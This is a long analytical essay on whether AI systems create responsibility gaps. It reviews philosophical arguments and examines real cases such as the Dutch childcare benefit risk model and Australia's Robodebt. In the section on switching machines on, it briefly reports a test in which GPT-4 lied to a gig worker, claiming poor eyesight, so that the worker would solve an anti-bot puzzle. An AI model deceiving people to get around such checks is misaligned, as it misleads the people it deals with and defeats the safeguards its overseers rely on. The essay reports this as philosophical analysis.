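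Matthias would answer, as he did about lifts, that a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible. A woman who has been told she may have cancer wants to know who answers for her result, and she can't learn that from the 2 percent figure.

Comparing the classifier with a human radiologist gives this some support. If a radiologist misreads a patient's scan, she can ask whether he was tired or in a hurry, and the answer may show that he was at fault. She can't sensibly ask this about the classifier. Any fault lies in earlier decisions that people made for all 50,000 scans. If radiologists would also have produced 1,000 false alarms, 200 of them through carelessness, then after the switch to the classifier the same number of people get false alarms, but nobody has been careless towards any of them.

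Matthias would presumably count this as a loss. But the 200 people are no worse off than before, and it is hard to see why they should now have someone to blame when the other 800 never did. Managers can be blamed if the programme was a bad idea or the hospital ran it badly. Otherwise, the false alarms are much like the vaccine reactions.

### What could autonomy excuse?

Königs challenges the view that responsibility gaps exist with the example of an engineer who designs, programs and operates a highly autonomous vehicle by herself, so that the problem of many hands doesn't arise. Once she sends it out, she can't control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate the risks, and it injures some bystanders. She lacks control in the way Matthias describes, yet she is clearly to blame. She would be more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high,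 or had wanted the vehicle to hurt someone.

Königs thinks even believers in gaps must accept this, and he notes that Sparrow seems to. He finds one exception, the philosopher John Danaher, who denies that negligence is enough for retributive blame. If Danaher is right, though, someone who is negligent with a hammer also escapes retributive blame, so the machine's autonomy doesn't explain why no one can be blamed.

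Believers in gaps must then either say that a machine's autonomy excuses even carelessness and malice, which Königs calls extremely implausible, or accept that careless and malicious people remain to blame. If they accept this, they must describe some other conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine causes the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused it. Königs says that nobody has done so, though he doesn't rule out that somebody might. But he adds that if a gap requires that someone ought to be held responsible, as the definition used here does, his claim would be that gaps do not exist.

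One possible reply is that failing to inspect the program seems blameworthy for an ordinary machine but excusable for a learning one. A manufacturer who sold a lift without anyone having read its hand-written control program would be careless, but selling a neural network without having read its rules isn't careless in the same way, because it has no readable rules.

Königs could answer that the manufacturer should have considered the lack of readable rules when deciding whether to sell the system. That reply works when a readable program would have done the job as well, but it is weaker if Kiener is right that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to understand. A careful hospital might then choose the unreadable system because it performs better, and a patient might be harmed by an error that inspecting ordinary code would have revealed. This case seems to be the best candidate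 for what Königs asked for, but a believer in responsibility gaps still has to explain why somebody ought to answer for the error when the alternative would have harmed more patients.

Another reply draws on a case of Kiener's. Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Suppose Carol tested the software thoroughly and Dan had no reason to doubt it. A human driver who accelerated in fog on such tyres would be careless, but no person did that here.

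The fog case shows how blame can disappear when a machine takes over a task, but it doesn't quite meet Königs's challenge. He asked for an example of human conduct that a machine's autonomy excuses, and here, as with the careless radiologists, the conduct no longer happens. A believer in gaps might reply that this is the wrong test, since machines are useful because they do what people used to do. Königs would still want to know why the crash is more than an accident. Kiener's answer is that Carol and Dan are both answerable for it, although neither is to blame.

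### Switching on, handing over and taking a risk

Several writers argue that careful people remain responsible because of something they did before the machine acted. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, points to the act of switching the machine on. He begins with a test in which the language model GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to persuade a gig worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out bots. The testers had nudged the model but had not expressly told it to tell this lie.

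Calderonio then imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person must press a button to start each cycle. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots alter the design and build a makeshift part. The car works but differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. They ran a program that lets them adapt, and they could not have ignored the button, whereas a person whose alarm clock rings can stay in bed. Sparrow compares AI systems to children who have left home, but Calderonio replies that an AI system never leaves its users' care, because every operation depends on someone's input. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person could have chosen not to launch it and could foresee that it might make errors, so others can blame her.

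But the button gives a person control only over whether anything happens, not over what happens. Someone who starts a car with a hidden brake defect has the same kind of control, and nobody blames him for the crash. If switching a machine on were enough, the control condition would never excuse anyone who had used one. In the example of the officer, the reason to hold her responsible is that she foresaw errors, and Himmelreich had already argued that control over a risk can ground responsibility. Calderonio concedes part of this, saying that holding the person at the button entirely responsible for the altered car "may be too much" and that his argument may narrow the gap without closing it entirely.

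It is also hard to identify a person who starts each action of some current systems. A recommender may still be running years after the engineers who launched it have left the company. An AI agent may begin a task because a timer went off or a stranger sent an email. Somebody set these systems up, but doing that is very different from starting each cycle of a factory machine.

Porter gives a better account of why an earlier decision matters, though she first grants much of what Matthias says. In one of her cases, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. Physical therapists helped to develop the robots, which adapt to each resident. A resident called Tom states his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter borrows from the philosophers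 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza the idea that people control an outcome only if what produces it responds to their reasons. No carer would treat the noise of a lawnmower as a reason to lift harder. Porter therefore accepts that the usual conditions of control and knowledge fail in cases like this.

Porter denies that a gap follows. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control or awareness at that moment, but people trace responsibility back to the driver's decision to drink and drive. Porter similarly traces responsibility for Tom's injury to the people who took part in handing the task to a machine: the staff who used the robot, the regulators who approved it and the developers who set its limits. Because they gave up control knowingly, the injury is attributable to them, which means that it is a proper basis for judging them morally. That alone does not make them blameworthy,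 but they are to blame if they were negligent, if they ignored moral values when they assessed the risk, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk to residents.

Tracing holds that the drunk driver is to blame for the accident because she did something wrong when she got into the car. The comparison with her fails if the care home chose a well-tested robot for good reasons, because there is then no earlier wrong to trace the injury back to. Porter's distinction allows for this, since she would attribute the injury to the staff without blaming them. But someone who thinks a responsibility gap exists whenever no one is to blame will say that Tom's case still contains one.

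Porter's test of purpose still matters for the present view. A cancer screening programme would probably pass it. A recommender that exposes teenagers to harmful material to sell advertising might fail, even if its engineers were careful. If she is right, whoever decided the risk was worth taking is to blame for some harms that seem to be nobody's fault.

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann go further and argue that responsibility doesn't require control over events once they are under way. They describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she knew that one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive, and they conclude that she is responsible. They say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of the occupant of a self-driving car. Neither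 can know when or where an accident will happen, but both know, or should know, what kinds of accident are possible.

But every driver knows that she might hit a cyclist. The driver with epilepsy differs in that her risk is unusually high, and perhaps she should have stayed at home. If knowing of a risk and going ahead were enough for blame, Kiener's lorry driver, who took every care, would be as fair a target as a reckless one. Lauwaert and Oimann soften this by saying that a responsible person is only a candidate for punishment and may not deserve any. Their choice of the car's occupant as the responsible person is also awkward. A passenger in a driverless taxi has about as much say in how it drives as a passenger on a bus, and the company that runs the taxi seems a better candidate.

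They concede that a gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. This exception covers few cases involving a classifier or a self-driving car, since people know fairly well what such systems can get wrong. It covers more cases involving an AI agent that can send emails, make payments and delete files. How many more depends on how precisely people have to foresee the harm. People can foresee that an agent might do some damage, but not that it will pay a particular forged invoice on a particular day.

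A sensible middle course is to ask whether people could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to take a precaution. The forged invoice passes this test, because a company that knows an agent might pay one can require a person to approve payments. An incident that failed the test would be much better evidence that responsibility gaps already exist than one that merely surprised the agent's owner.

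### An older disagreement about responsibility

Two people could agree on every fact about the screening programme, down to the last false alarm, and still disagree about whether anyone is responsible for them. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think this is because the dispute is largely an old one in new dress. (Oimann also co-wrote the chapter with the epileptic driver, but here she and Tollon take no side on whether gaps exist.)

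They trace the dispute to a question that the philosopher Peter Strawson raised in 1962, which is whether being responsible comes before holding people responsible or the other way round. Some philosophers think a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as how much control she had and what she knew. On this view, other people's anger is at most evidence of those facts. Others think that responsibility consists of resentment, blame and similar reactions. If everyone began to blame small children, a philosopher who puts the facts first could say that everyone was wrong, because children lack the necessary abilities. One who puts the reactions first needs another reason to call the blame wrong, and usually adds that a reaction must be fitting as well as common.

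Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors according to the language they use. Sparrow and Heather Roff, who writes about autonomous weapons, put the facts first and believe in gaps. Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also put the facts first but are sceptical of gaps. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put the practice of holding people responsible first and deny that there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who puts the practice first and believes in gaps. This makes sense, because people can adapt a practice to a new machine, whereas a manufacturer's past lack of control is a fact they can't change.

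The sorting is rough. Danaher counts as a sceptic, for example, although he is known for describing the gap that arises when people want retribution but nobody deserves it. Oimann and Tollon also go too far when they conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility and not in any advanced technology. Sparrow and Himmelreich are in the same camp on what comes first, but they disagree about whether a commander has enough control. For both, it matters whether a system keeps changing after its tests and whether anyone has time to stop it.

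Still, their diagnosis affects what could count as evidence. For someone who puts the facts first, the useful evidence is about what people knew and could control, such as test results, warnings, and records of who could have stopped the system, and surveys of whom the public blames are of little use. Someone who puts the practice first has to take such surveys seriously, including the finding, which Oimann and Tollon stress, that people are often willing to blame robots. That person must either accept that robots might be proper targets of blame or explain why blaming them isn't fitting.

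Oimann and Tollon also ask for concrete cases, because most of the literature discusses weapons and cars in general terms, without describing what a particular system can do. Cases can show whether anyone had at least control over the risk, and whether the people involved were as careful as the philosophers' examples assume, but they can't settle whether control over a risk is enough for blame.

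## Whether organisations that use machine learning create gaps without full autonomy

Matthias and Sparrow looked for responsibility gaps in machines that escape the control of their makers and users. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also look for them in the organisations that buy and run machines. They hold that a bureaucracy or a company can create gaps with limited AI that learns little, and that machines which learn and act on their own sometimes only make an existing problem worse. If they are right, responsibility gaps could already exist even if today's machines aren't very autonomous. For example, an agency could create a gap by using software that its staff review every morning.

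### What opens each of the four gaps

A carmaker's driver-assistance system shows how a culpability gap might arise. The carmaker sells the car, a second company supplies its digital systems and a third develops the learning software, partly with data from other people's driving. One public body sets technical standards, another regulates traffic and another licenses drivers. Their work can combine in ways that none of them foresees, and the result is even harder to predict because the software learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that someone in this network can cause an avoidable crash and still have a legitimate excuse.

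A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented may still have been avoidable, if the contributors could have prevented it together. Suppose the camera supplier knew that its lens flared in low sun, and the software company knew that flare confused its program, but neither knew what the other knew. Neither company is obviously to blame for its own part, but it is fair to ask why nobody had the job of putting the two facts together. If the carmaker should have given someone that job, its managers are at fault and there is no responsibility gap.

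Opaque software is only one cause of a moral accountability gap in a hospital. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis may also have lost track of who decided what in a long chain of people and programs. Software companies may also withhold how their programs work, even when their own engineers understand it, because they fear industrial espionage and want customers to depend on their support services.

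Public accountability gaps have more to do with where decisions are made. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues, who describe how public agencies used to rely on case managers who met citizens and had considerable discretion. Much of that discretion has since passed to the IT experts who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. The public rarely sees their work, and many of them are employees of private contractors who don't answer to voters. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks tells of contractors who could not or would not disclose why the systems they ran for American states had made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits. (Software also helped Dutch and Australian agencies to demand money wrongly from large numbers of benefit claimants.)

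The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable, and that it isn't her job to limit their effects on privacy or well-being. Similarly, an engineer at a carmaker might make a driver-assistance system as smooth as possible and assume that another department is looking after safety. Other people know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it, or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that engineers are especially prone to this gap because their profession has never settled whether they are scientists, technicians or business people.

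It is debatable whether the sincere manager is to blame. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) contrasts two answers to this kind of question. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher thinks that a person can be responsible without ever having been aware of acting wrongly, if her ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and habits that make her who she is. On Sher's view, the manager is probably to blame, so there is no gap. On Zimmerman's view, a company can train its staff to do harm without deserving blame for it, even if it uses no machine learning.

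The two accountability gaps seldom leave everyone free of blame either. An agency that can't explain its decisions has usually signed a contract letting the supplier keep its software secret, and people can blame the officials who signed it. The culpability gap is therefore the only one of the four that directly supports the present view, and the case for it depends mostly on the problem of many hands.

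### How a committee can do what none of its members wanted

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, in an article about public officials. The Alan Turing Institute's *Collective and Distributed Responsibility* lists climate change, medical negligence and public policy among the areas the problem affects. Often the only difficulty is finding out who did what, and a good investigation would solve it. But sometimes an organisation does something that none of its members chose, and then it is less clear that an investigator would find anyone to blame.

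Suppose a hospital asks a committee of a doctor, a nurse and an IT manager to decide whether to buy software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The hospital will buy the software if it meets three conditions. The committee decides by a separate majority vote whether it meets each one.

| Member | Is it accurate enough? | Can staff correct it in time? | Will the supplier repair faults quickly? | Member's own view |
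|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | No | Yes | Yes | Don't buy |
| Nurse | Yes | No | Yes | Don't buy |
| IT manager | Yes | Yes | No | Don't buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule says buy |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the hospital buys the software, although all three members think it shouldn't. Nobody has lied or misread the rule. Philosophers call this kind of result a discursive dilemma.

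Suppose the software is inaccurate, and a patient dies because it ranked her too low. The nurse and the IT manager both voted that it was accurate enough. If they had read only the sales brochure, they are to blame for that judgement, and the odd result of the vote doesn't excuse them. If they had relied on a careful trial whose results were misleading, they have an excuse, but so would a single buyer who had relied on the same trial. The only difference the vote makes is that both of them can truthfully say they were against the purchase.

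The members could have avoided the result by looking at the table and taking a final vote, but a large organisation may have no such table. The medical department may decide on accuracy in March, the nursing department on staffing in May and the procurement office on repairs in June, without anyone ever asking whether the hospital should buy the software. Whoever designed this procedure may not deserve blame either, since voting on separate conditions has the respectable purpose of giving the hospital reasons it can publish. So it is possible for everyone to act reasonably while the hospital does something they all consider unwise.

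Small errors can also add up without any vote. Suppose a benefit claimant's record passes through five organisations, each of which wrongly alters 1 record in 100 and regards that rate as acceptable. If the errors are independent, about 95.1 percent of records (0.99^5) will arrive intact, so about 4,900 of every 100,000 claimants will have a wrong record. Each organisation has met its own standard and can point out that it caused only about a fifth of the errors. The natural person to blame is whoever should have checked the total error rate. If no one had that duty, the blame may belong to the ministry that arranged the data exchange.

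*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* distinguishes difficulty in identifying who is to blame from what it calls misalignments of control. Investigators have a problem of identification when they can't tell which of the five organisations altered a record. Control is misaligned when nobody has the authority to stop a purchase that everyone opposes. Giving one person that authority would fix the misalignment, and anyone who could have seen the need for this and did nothing may be to blame. A gap of this kind is therefore most plausible the first time a procedure fails, and much less plausible after repeated failures.

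### If the gap is older than the machines

The committee example does not depend on machine learning, and would work equally well if the hospital were buying a lift. Da Silva points out that philosophers also discuss responsibility gaps in governments, companies and other groups. Someone could therefore accept that such gaps exist but deny that they show anything about AI. Königs's definition of a gap leads to the same result because it excludes the problem of many hands.

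In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI reduces to one of two older problems. A shorter version, *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), distinguishes three views, on which an AI system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that can't, or not a moral agent. Those who hold the first view should treat AI as they treat companies that can be responsible as a group. On the other two views, only people can bear responsibility, and the difficulty is how to distribute it among many of them.

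Few people think that current AI systems can bear responsibility, so the problem of many hands is the one that matters for now. Responsibility gaps can still exist even if they reduce to that problem. If the problem of many hands sometimes leaves nobody to blame, and organisations that use learning systems have that problem, then some harms involving those systems leave nobody to blame. Llorca Albareda's argument refutes the claim that AI has created a new kind of gap, but not the claim that gaps exist, which it may even support.

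Reducing these gaps to the problem of many hands also seems to leave out cases that involve only one person. In Königs's example, an engineer who designs, programs and runs a vehicle alone is careless and therefore to blame. If she had instead tested the vehicle thoroughly and it had still injured someone in a way she couldn't have predicted, Matthias would call this a gap. One could deny that it is a gap by calling it an accident, as Königs might, but not by appealing to the problem of many hands.

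Llorca Albareda does accept that some features are specific to AI. People now have to answer for large, complex databases and for the criteria used in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than other technologies. Wider use can make harm appear sooner. A procedure that fails once in ten thousand decisions may cause no harm for years in a small clinic, but it will cause harm every day in a program that makes a million decisions a week.

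Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI can leave nobody to blame but deny that this is new or troubling. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if the risk is as low as engineers can make it and no group has to bear too much of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is in dispute. They also don't want engineers to set the standard alone, because experts may honestly conclude that they did all they could be expected to do when a well-informed outsider would disagree. For a similar reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

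### What opacity adds

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci respond to the charge that these gaps are old mainly by arguing that machine learning adds technical opacity. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, give an example of what this could mean in a hospital. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but a diagnostic program classifies it as benign with high confidence. The program has a better record than he does, and he has perhaps been wrong when he disagreed with it before, so he accepts its result and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment came too late.

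If a colleague had given the second opinion, the radiologist could have asked her which part of the image had persuaded her, and he might have found that she had misread a shadow. He can't do this with the program. Suppose that when he and the program disagree, the program is right 80 times out of 100. He would make 20 errors by always accepting its result and 80 by always rejecting it, so he does better to accept it. If he could also inspect its reasons and detect half of its mistakes, without rejecting any correct results, he would make only 10 errors. So 10 of the 20 errors are due to the program's opacity, and he isn't to blame for them. Unlike the committee's problem, this one has to do with machine learning.

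Lang and colleagues call those who reject gaps "deniers", and describe two of their arguments. The first is that a machine's errors may fall within accepted standards. A factory may be allowed to deliver a batch with 2.5 percent defective goods, and perhaps a diagnostic program that is wrong in 2.5 percent of cases is also good enough, so that no one has done wrong when it errs. Alex London adds that opacity isn't new in medicine, because doctors often can't fully explain their overall impression of a patient or how some of the drugs they prescribe work. The second argument is that responsibility can be traced back to a person. Ezio Di Nucci holds that whoever hands a task to a machine remains as responsible for the result as if she had done it herself.

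London's point weakens the contrast with the human colleague but doesn't remove it, since even a poor explanation gives the radiologist something to check. Di Nucci's argument seems too harsh on the radiologist, who would have made more mistakes by trusting himself, but it applies better to the hospital. The hospital could have required a biopsy whenever either the radiologist or the program suspected cancer, and this patient would then have had one. That rule would lead to more unnecessary biopsies, and a hospital might have good reason to reject it. But someone had to weigh those biopsies against the cancers they would detect, and that person didn't need to know how the program reached its conclusions to do so.

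Santoni de Sio and Mecacci come close to conceding this. They write that the manager of a car company, or the head of a road safety agency, can be culpable for allowing a vehicle on public roads if they knew that nobody could predict or explain its behaviour well enough. In their view, making a program explainable is neither necessary nor sufficient to close the gaps. An explanation may come too late to prevent harm, and people who know a program's limits can answer for deciding to use it even if it remains opaque. Opacity therefore excuses the radiologist more easily than it excuses the hospital. A gap remains only if the hospital's decision to use the program on these terms was also reasonable.

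### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks the difficulty in organisations is that too many people are responsible. On his account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm, as Williams's blameless lorry driver did.

Kiener uses an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why someone who did nothing wrong should owe an answer. If a parent has a reason to take his children to the beach and can't do so today, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver can no longer protect the child, and answering to the parents is the next best thing. Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of why such a driver can't simply dismiss the death.

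A small contribution is enough to make someone answerable, and sharing answerability with others doesn't reduce it, although a larger contribution may strengthen the obligation to answer. Someone who contributed nothing isn't answerable. In another of Kiener's cases about Carol and Dan, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. If the glitch hadn't occurred, a fault in Carol's backup system would have made the car speed up instead. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol's system didn't contribute to it.

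This leads Kiener to a dilemma. Demanding an answer from everyone who contributed is impractical, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. His conditions may also be harder to apply than he suggests. To know that Dan is answerable and Carol isn't, someone has to establish which system made the car speed up, and investigators may not be able to when the car runs learning software from several companies. The victim then doesn't know whom to ask, even if Kiener's conditions would settle who is answerable once the facts were known.

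Suppose that forty people worked on a program that wrongly rejected a woman's benefit claim, and that each of them tells her how carefully they did their own part. She may learn a good deal about testing and data entry but not why the program rejected her claim. If so, the public accountability gap would remain even though many people were answerable.

Kiener doesn't deny that everyone may be blameless, but he asks why anyone would still need blame once people answer properly for the harm they cause. He thinks blame is needed only when the answers reveal a fault. If he is right, there is no gap when everyone is blameless. A defender of the view that gaps already exist has to explain what a victim lacks when everyone involved has answered honestly and none of them was at fault. The desire for someone to punish isn't a good enough explanation, since perhaps nobody ought to satisfy it.

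### Taking responsibility for a harm nobody chose

Goetze accepts that nobody may be blameworthy when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that its developers should still take responsibility. Similarly, when a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls the parents' relation to the child's act "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins.

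Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is complete. Their profession also puts them in a good position to foresee and correct harm. If a military drone kills a child, Goetze thinks the developers should apologise, help to explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and change the system, or perhaps give up military contracts. Officers and politicians who authorised the drone have similar duties.

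This remedy for the gap in blame presupposes that the gap exists. Goetze writes that the gap is common to all autonomous systems and to many computer systems that don't use AI, and suggests that something similar arises with cars and pet dogs. So Goetze supports the view that gaps exist now but gives little support to the idea that learning systems are special. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that opaque medical software creates gaps, and that clinicians, hospitals and programmers should voluntarily share responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for.

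Goetze's account has a weakness when applied to large organisations. On this account, the duty to take responsibility is stronger when the connection to the harm matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. A programmer who loves her work would then owe its victims more than a colleague who works only for the salary. Goetze can reply that both have the same professional duties, but then the duty comes mostly from the profession, and Goetze criticises other writers for relying on professional codes without explaining why programmers in particular should answer for the harm. If developers refuse to take responsibility, others may be able to blame them for refusing, but this is different from blaming them for the child's death.

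### Blame without a sense of responsibility

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a gap in blame. Khomkhunsorn first sets aside harms for which nobody ought to be blamed, such as the death of a pedestrian who runs in front of an attentive driver. For the remaining harms, Khomkhunsorn holds that blame doesn't require direct control of the machine. It is enough that people designed the whole arrangement of staff, software and rules to respond to human reasons, and that they can supervise it and step in. Any morally unacceptable harm it causes then reflects a failure by designers, operators, supervisors or others.

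The difficulty is that "failure" can mean either a fault or an unsuccessful attempt. The care-home robot that wrenched Tom's arms failed to respond to human reasons, but its developers may have done everything anyone could ask of them. If so, Khomkhunsorn must either count Tom's injury as blameless harm or blame people who took every care. The argument also describes how organisations should be designed, so it can't rule out a gap in an agency whose managers never designed it that way, although they may well be to blame for that.

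Khomkhunsorn does find a gap in accountability, meaning that people no longer see an AI system's results as their own. They trust the system too much, stop watching it closely and gradually lose the skills needed to correct it. The engineer Mary Cummings, whose work Khomkhunsorn cites, calls the resulting distance a moral buffer. This is a particular risk with reliable systems, because staff who almost never find a mistake soon stop looking for one.

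An official may feel that the computer made the decision. That is a real problem, but it isn't a responsibility gap in the sense that matters for the view that gaps already exist. The official still owes the claimant an explanation, and Khomkhunsorn accepts that people can justifiably blame someone who doesn't feel responsible. The loss of skill comes closer to a gap. A radiologist who has accepted a program's results for ten years may no longer be able to recognise its mistakes, and it might be unfair to blame her for missing one. But her hospital could have kept her in practice during those years, so it may be to blame instead.

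## Case records from public agencies, roads and customer service

The radiologist, the hospital committee and the care-home robot are invented cases, so a philosopher can stipulate that everyone took care, whereas investigators of real cases have to find out whether they did. Detailed official records exist for five systems that people actually used: a risk model at the Dutch tax authority, an Australian debt scheme, an Uber test car, a Tesla on Autopilot and an airline's chatbot. The questions asked about the Kenwood alert apply to all five, especially what the software contributed, who could have prevented the harm, and why anyone who should have answered for it has not.

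### A learning model at the Dutch tax authority

For years the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters for small mistakes in their childcare benefit claims. It demanded large repayments and drove many families into debt. The state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. People often describe the case as the failure of a self-learning algorithm.

The algorithm played a smaller part in the scandal than its reputation suggests. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch lower house, describes how the algorithm originated. On April 21, 2013, a television programme reported on benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later, three senior officials decided to speed up work on a risk model that the consultancy Deloitte had recently proposed. Staff developed, tested and launched it over the long weekend of the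 king's inauguration.

Employees with years of experience chose the model's risk indicators. For housing benefit, these included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, how often she had moved, and whether her rent was divisible by ten. For childcare benefit, they included her income, whether she was single, and the age of her citizen service number, which indicates how long someone has lived in the country. Nobody tested beforehand whether these indicators predicted mistakes. The model combined them into a score for each application, and staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand every month until late 2019.

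Sander Koemans, a Deloitte manager, said at a public hearing of the Tweede Kamer (2023) that part of his team's task was to help make the agency's existing risk model self-learning. The model was trained on applications that staff had already judged right or wrong. But the agency went months without retraining it, and in 2016 Deloitte advised training it on new cases. The consultants' complaint that the model changed too little is the opposite of Matthias's worry about machines that change too much for anyone to check them.

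In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits agency counted the people affected. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of those applications. About 5,500 of those people, or 7 percent, are also recognised victims of the scandal. Most recognised victims were not people the model had selected. The model never decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit, but the agency used its scores more widely than its designers intended. It passed them to fraud teams and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies.

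The same study compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks, and found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the comparison group for housing benefit turned out to be unsuitable, and staff could have treated both groups badly. In the childcare files, 221 of the applicants selected by the model did not fully answer the agency's letter, and staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, they sent one to 14 out of 197. The others lost some or all of their benefit without a second letter. The study also didn't examine whether the model had picked the right people to check, although the discrimination occurred in that selection.

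Discrimination of this kind doesn't require machine learning, because a clerk can apply a discriminatory rule by hand. In 2010, three years before the model, an official memo proposed a points system that gave an applicant 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one. The agency also used a rule that sent anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year for a manual check. Since parents with low incomes receive the largest childcare benefits, the rule singled out the poorest families.

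The consequences fell mostly on institutions. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for using nationality data unlawfully, including in the risk model. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Four years later, members of parliament asked how many officials had faced sanctions. Two junior finance ministers replied in DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025) that this was a personnel matter on which they could not comment. They wrote that "the collective" had failed. They also doubted that anyone could still establish why the model used indicators of nationality or origin, because so little documentation survived.

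The parliamentary inquiry had run into the same obstacle. The ministry could supply only two training databases, and the model and the results of its monthly runs were missing. The committee writes that it looked more for reasons than for culprits, but adds that the events were not a natural phenomenon and all resulted from what individuals chose, did, failed to do or ignored.

Someone who thinks that organisations create responsibility gaps could object that the committee's certainty was unjustified. Deloitte assumed that the agency would assess the privacy risks, but the agency never did. Paul Veringmeier, who led the enforcement team, testified that such assessments were not yet customary in 2013 and that the agency believed it could reuse its own data in this way. His explanation resembles the excuse of the programmer who released a computer worm when worms were new.

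The excuse may cover the missing privacy assessment, but it hardly covers the use of nationality. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, pointed out that people don't have to be Dutch to receive the benefit, so the distinction was irrelevant. Anyone working on the model that weekend could have said so. Somebody is therefore very probably to blame for including the indicator, and investigators can't name the person because they lack the files. Missing files are a weaker reason to speak of a responsibility gap than an unreadable neural network would have been.

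### Robodebt, which did not learn

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no machine learning. People on benefits had to report their earnings every two weeks. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported. If the figures differed and she couldn't explain why, she received a demand for money.

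Suppose a student lives on benefits for 13 fortnights with no other income, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 per fortnight on average. Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, A$13,000 in total, although every report she made was correct. Anyone who tried the averaging rule on a seasonal worker would have found the fault in a few minutes.

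In 2021 the Federal Court put the number of people affected at about 433,000 and the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion. The government refunded what it had collected, agreed to pay another A$112 million, and in 2025 agreed to pay A$475 million more. The state has therefore taken financial responsibility for much of the harm.

Individuals have been held accountable for much less. In July 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) reviewed what happened next. In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate, essentially because doing so would add nothing of value in the public interest. It then opened an investigation in April 2025.

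The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its results in March 2026, in *Operation Myrtleford*. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for the cabinet. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission referred neither for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

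The commission found that the other four had not acted corruptly. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, they included Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The finding doesn't clear them of all blame, since a person can be careless without being corrupt, and the commission stressed that it had not re-examined the scheme as a whole.

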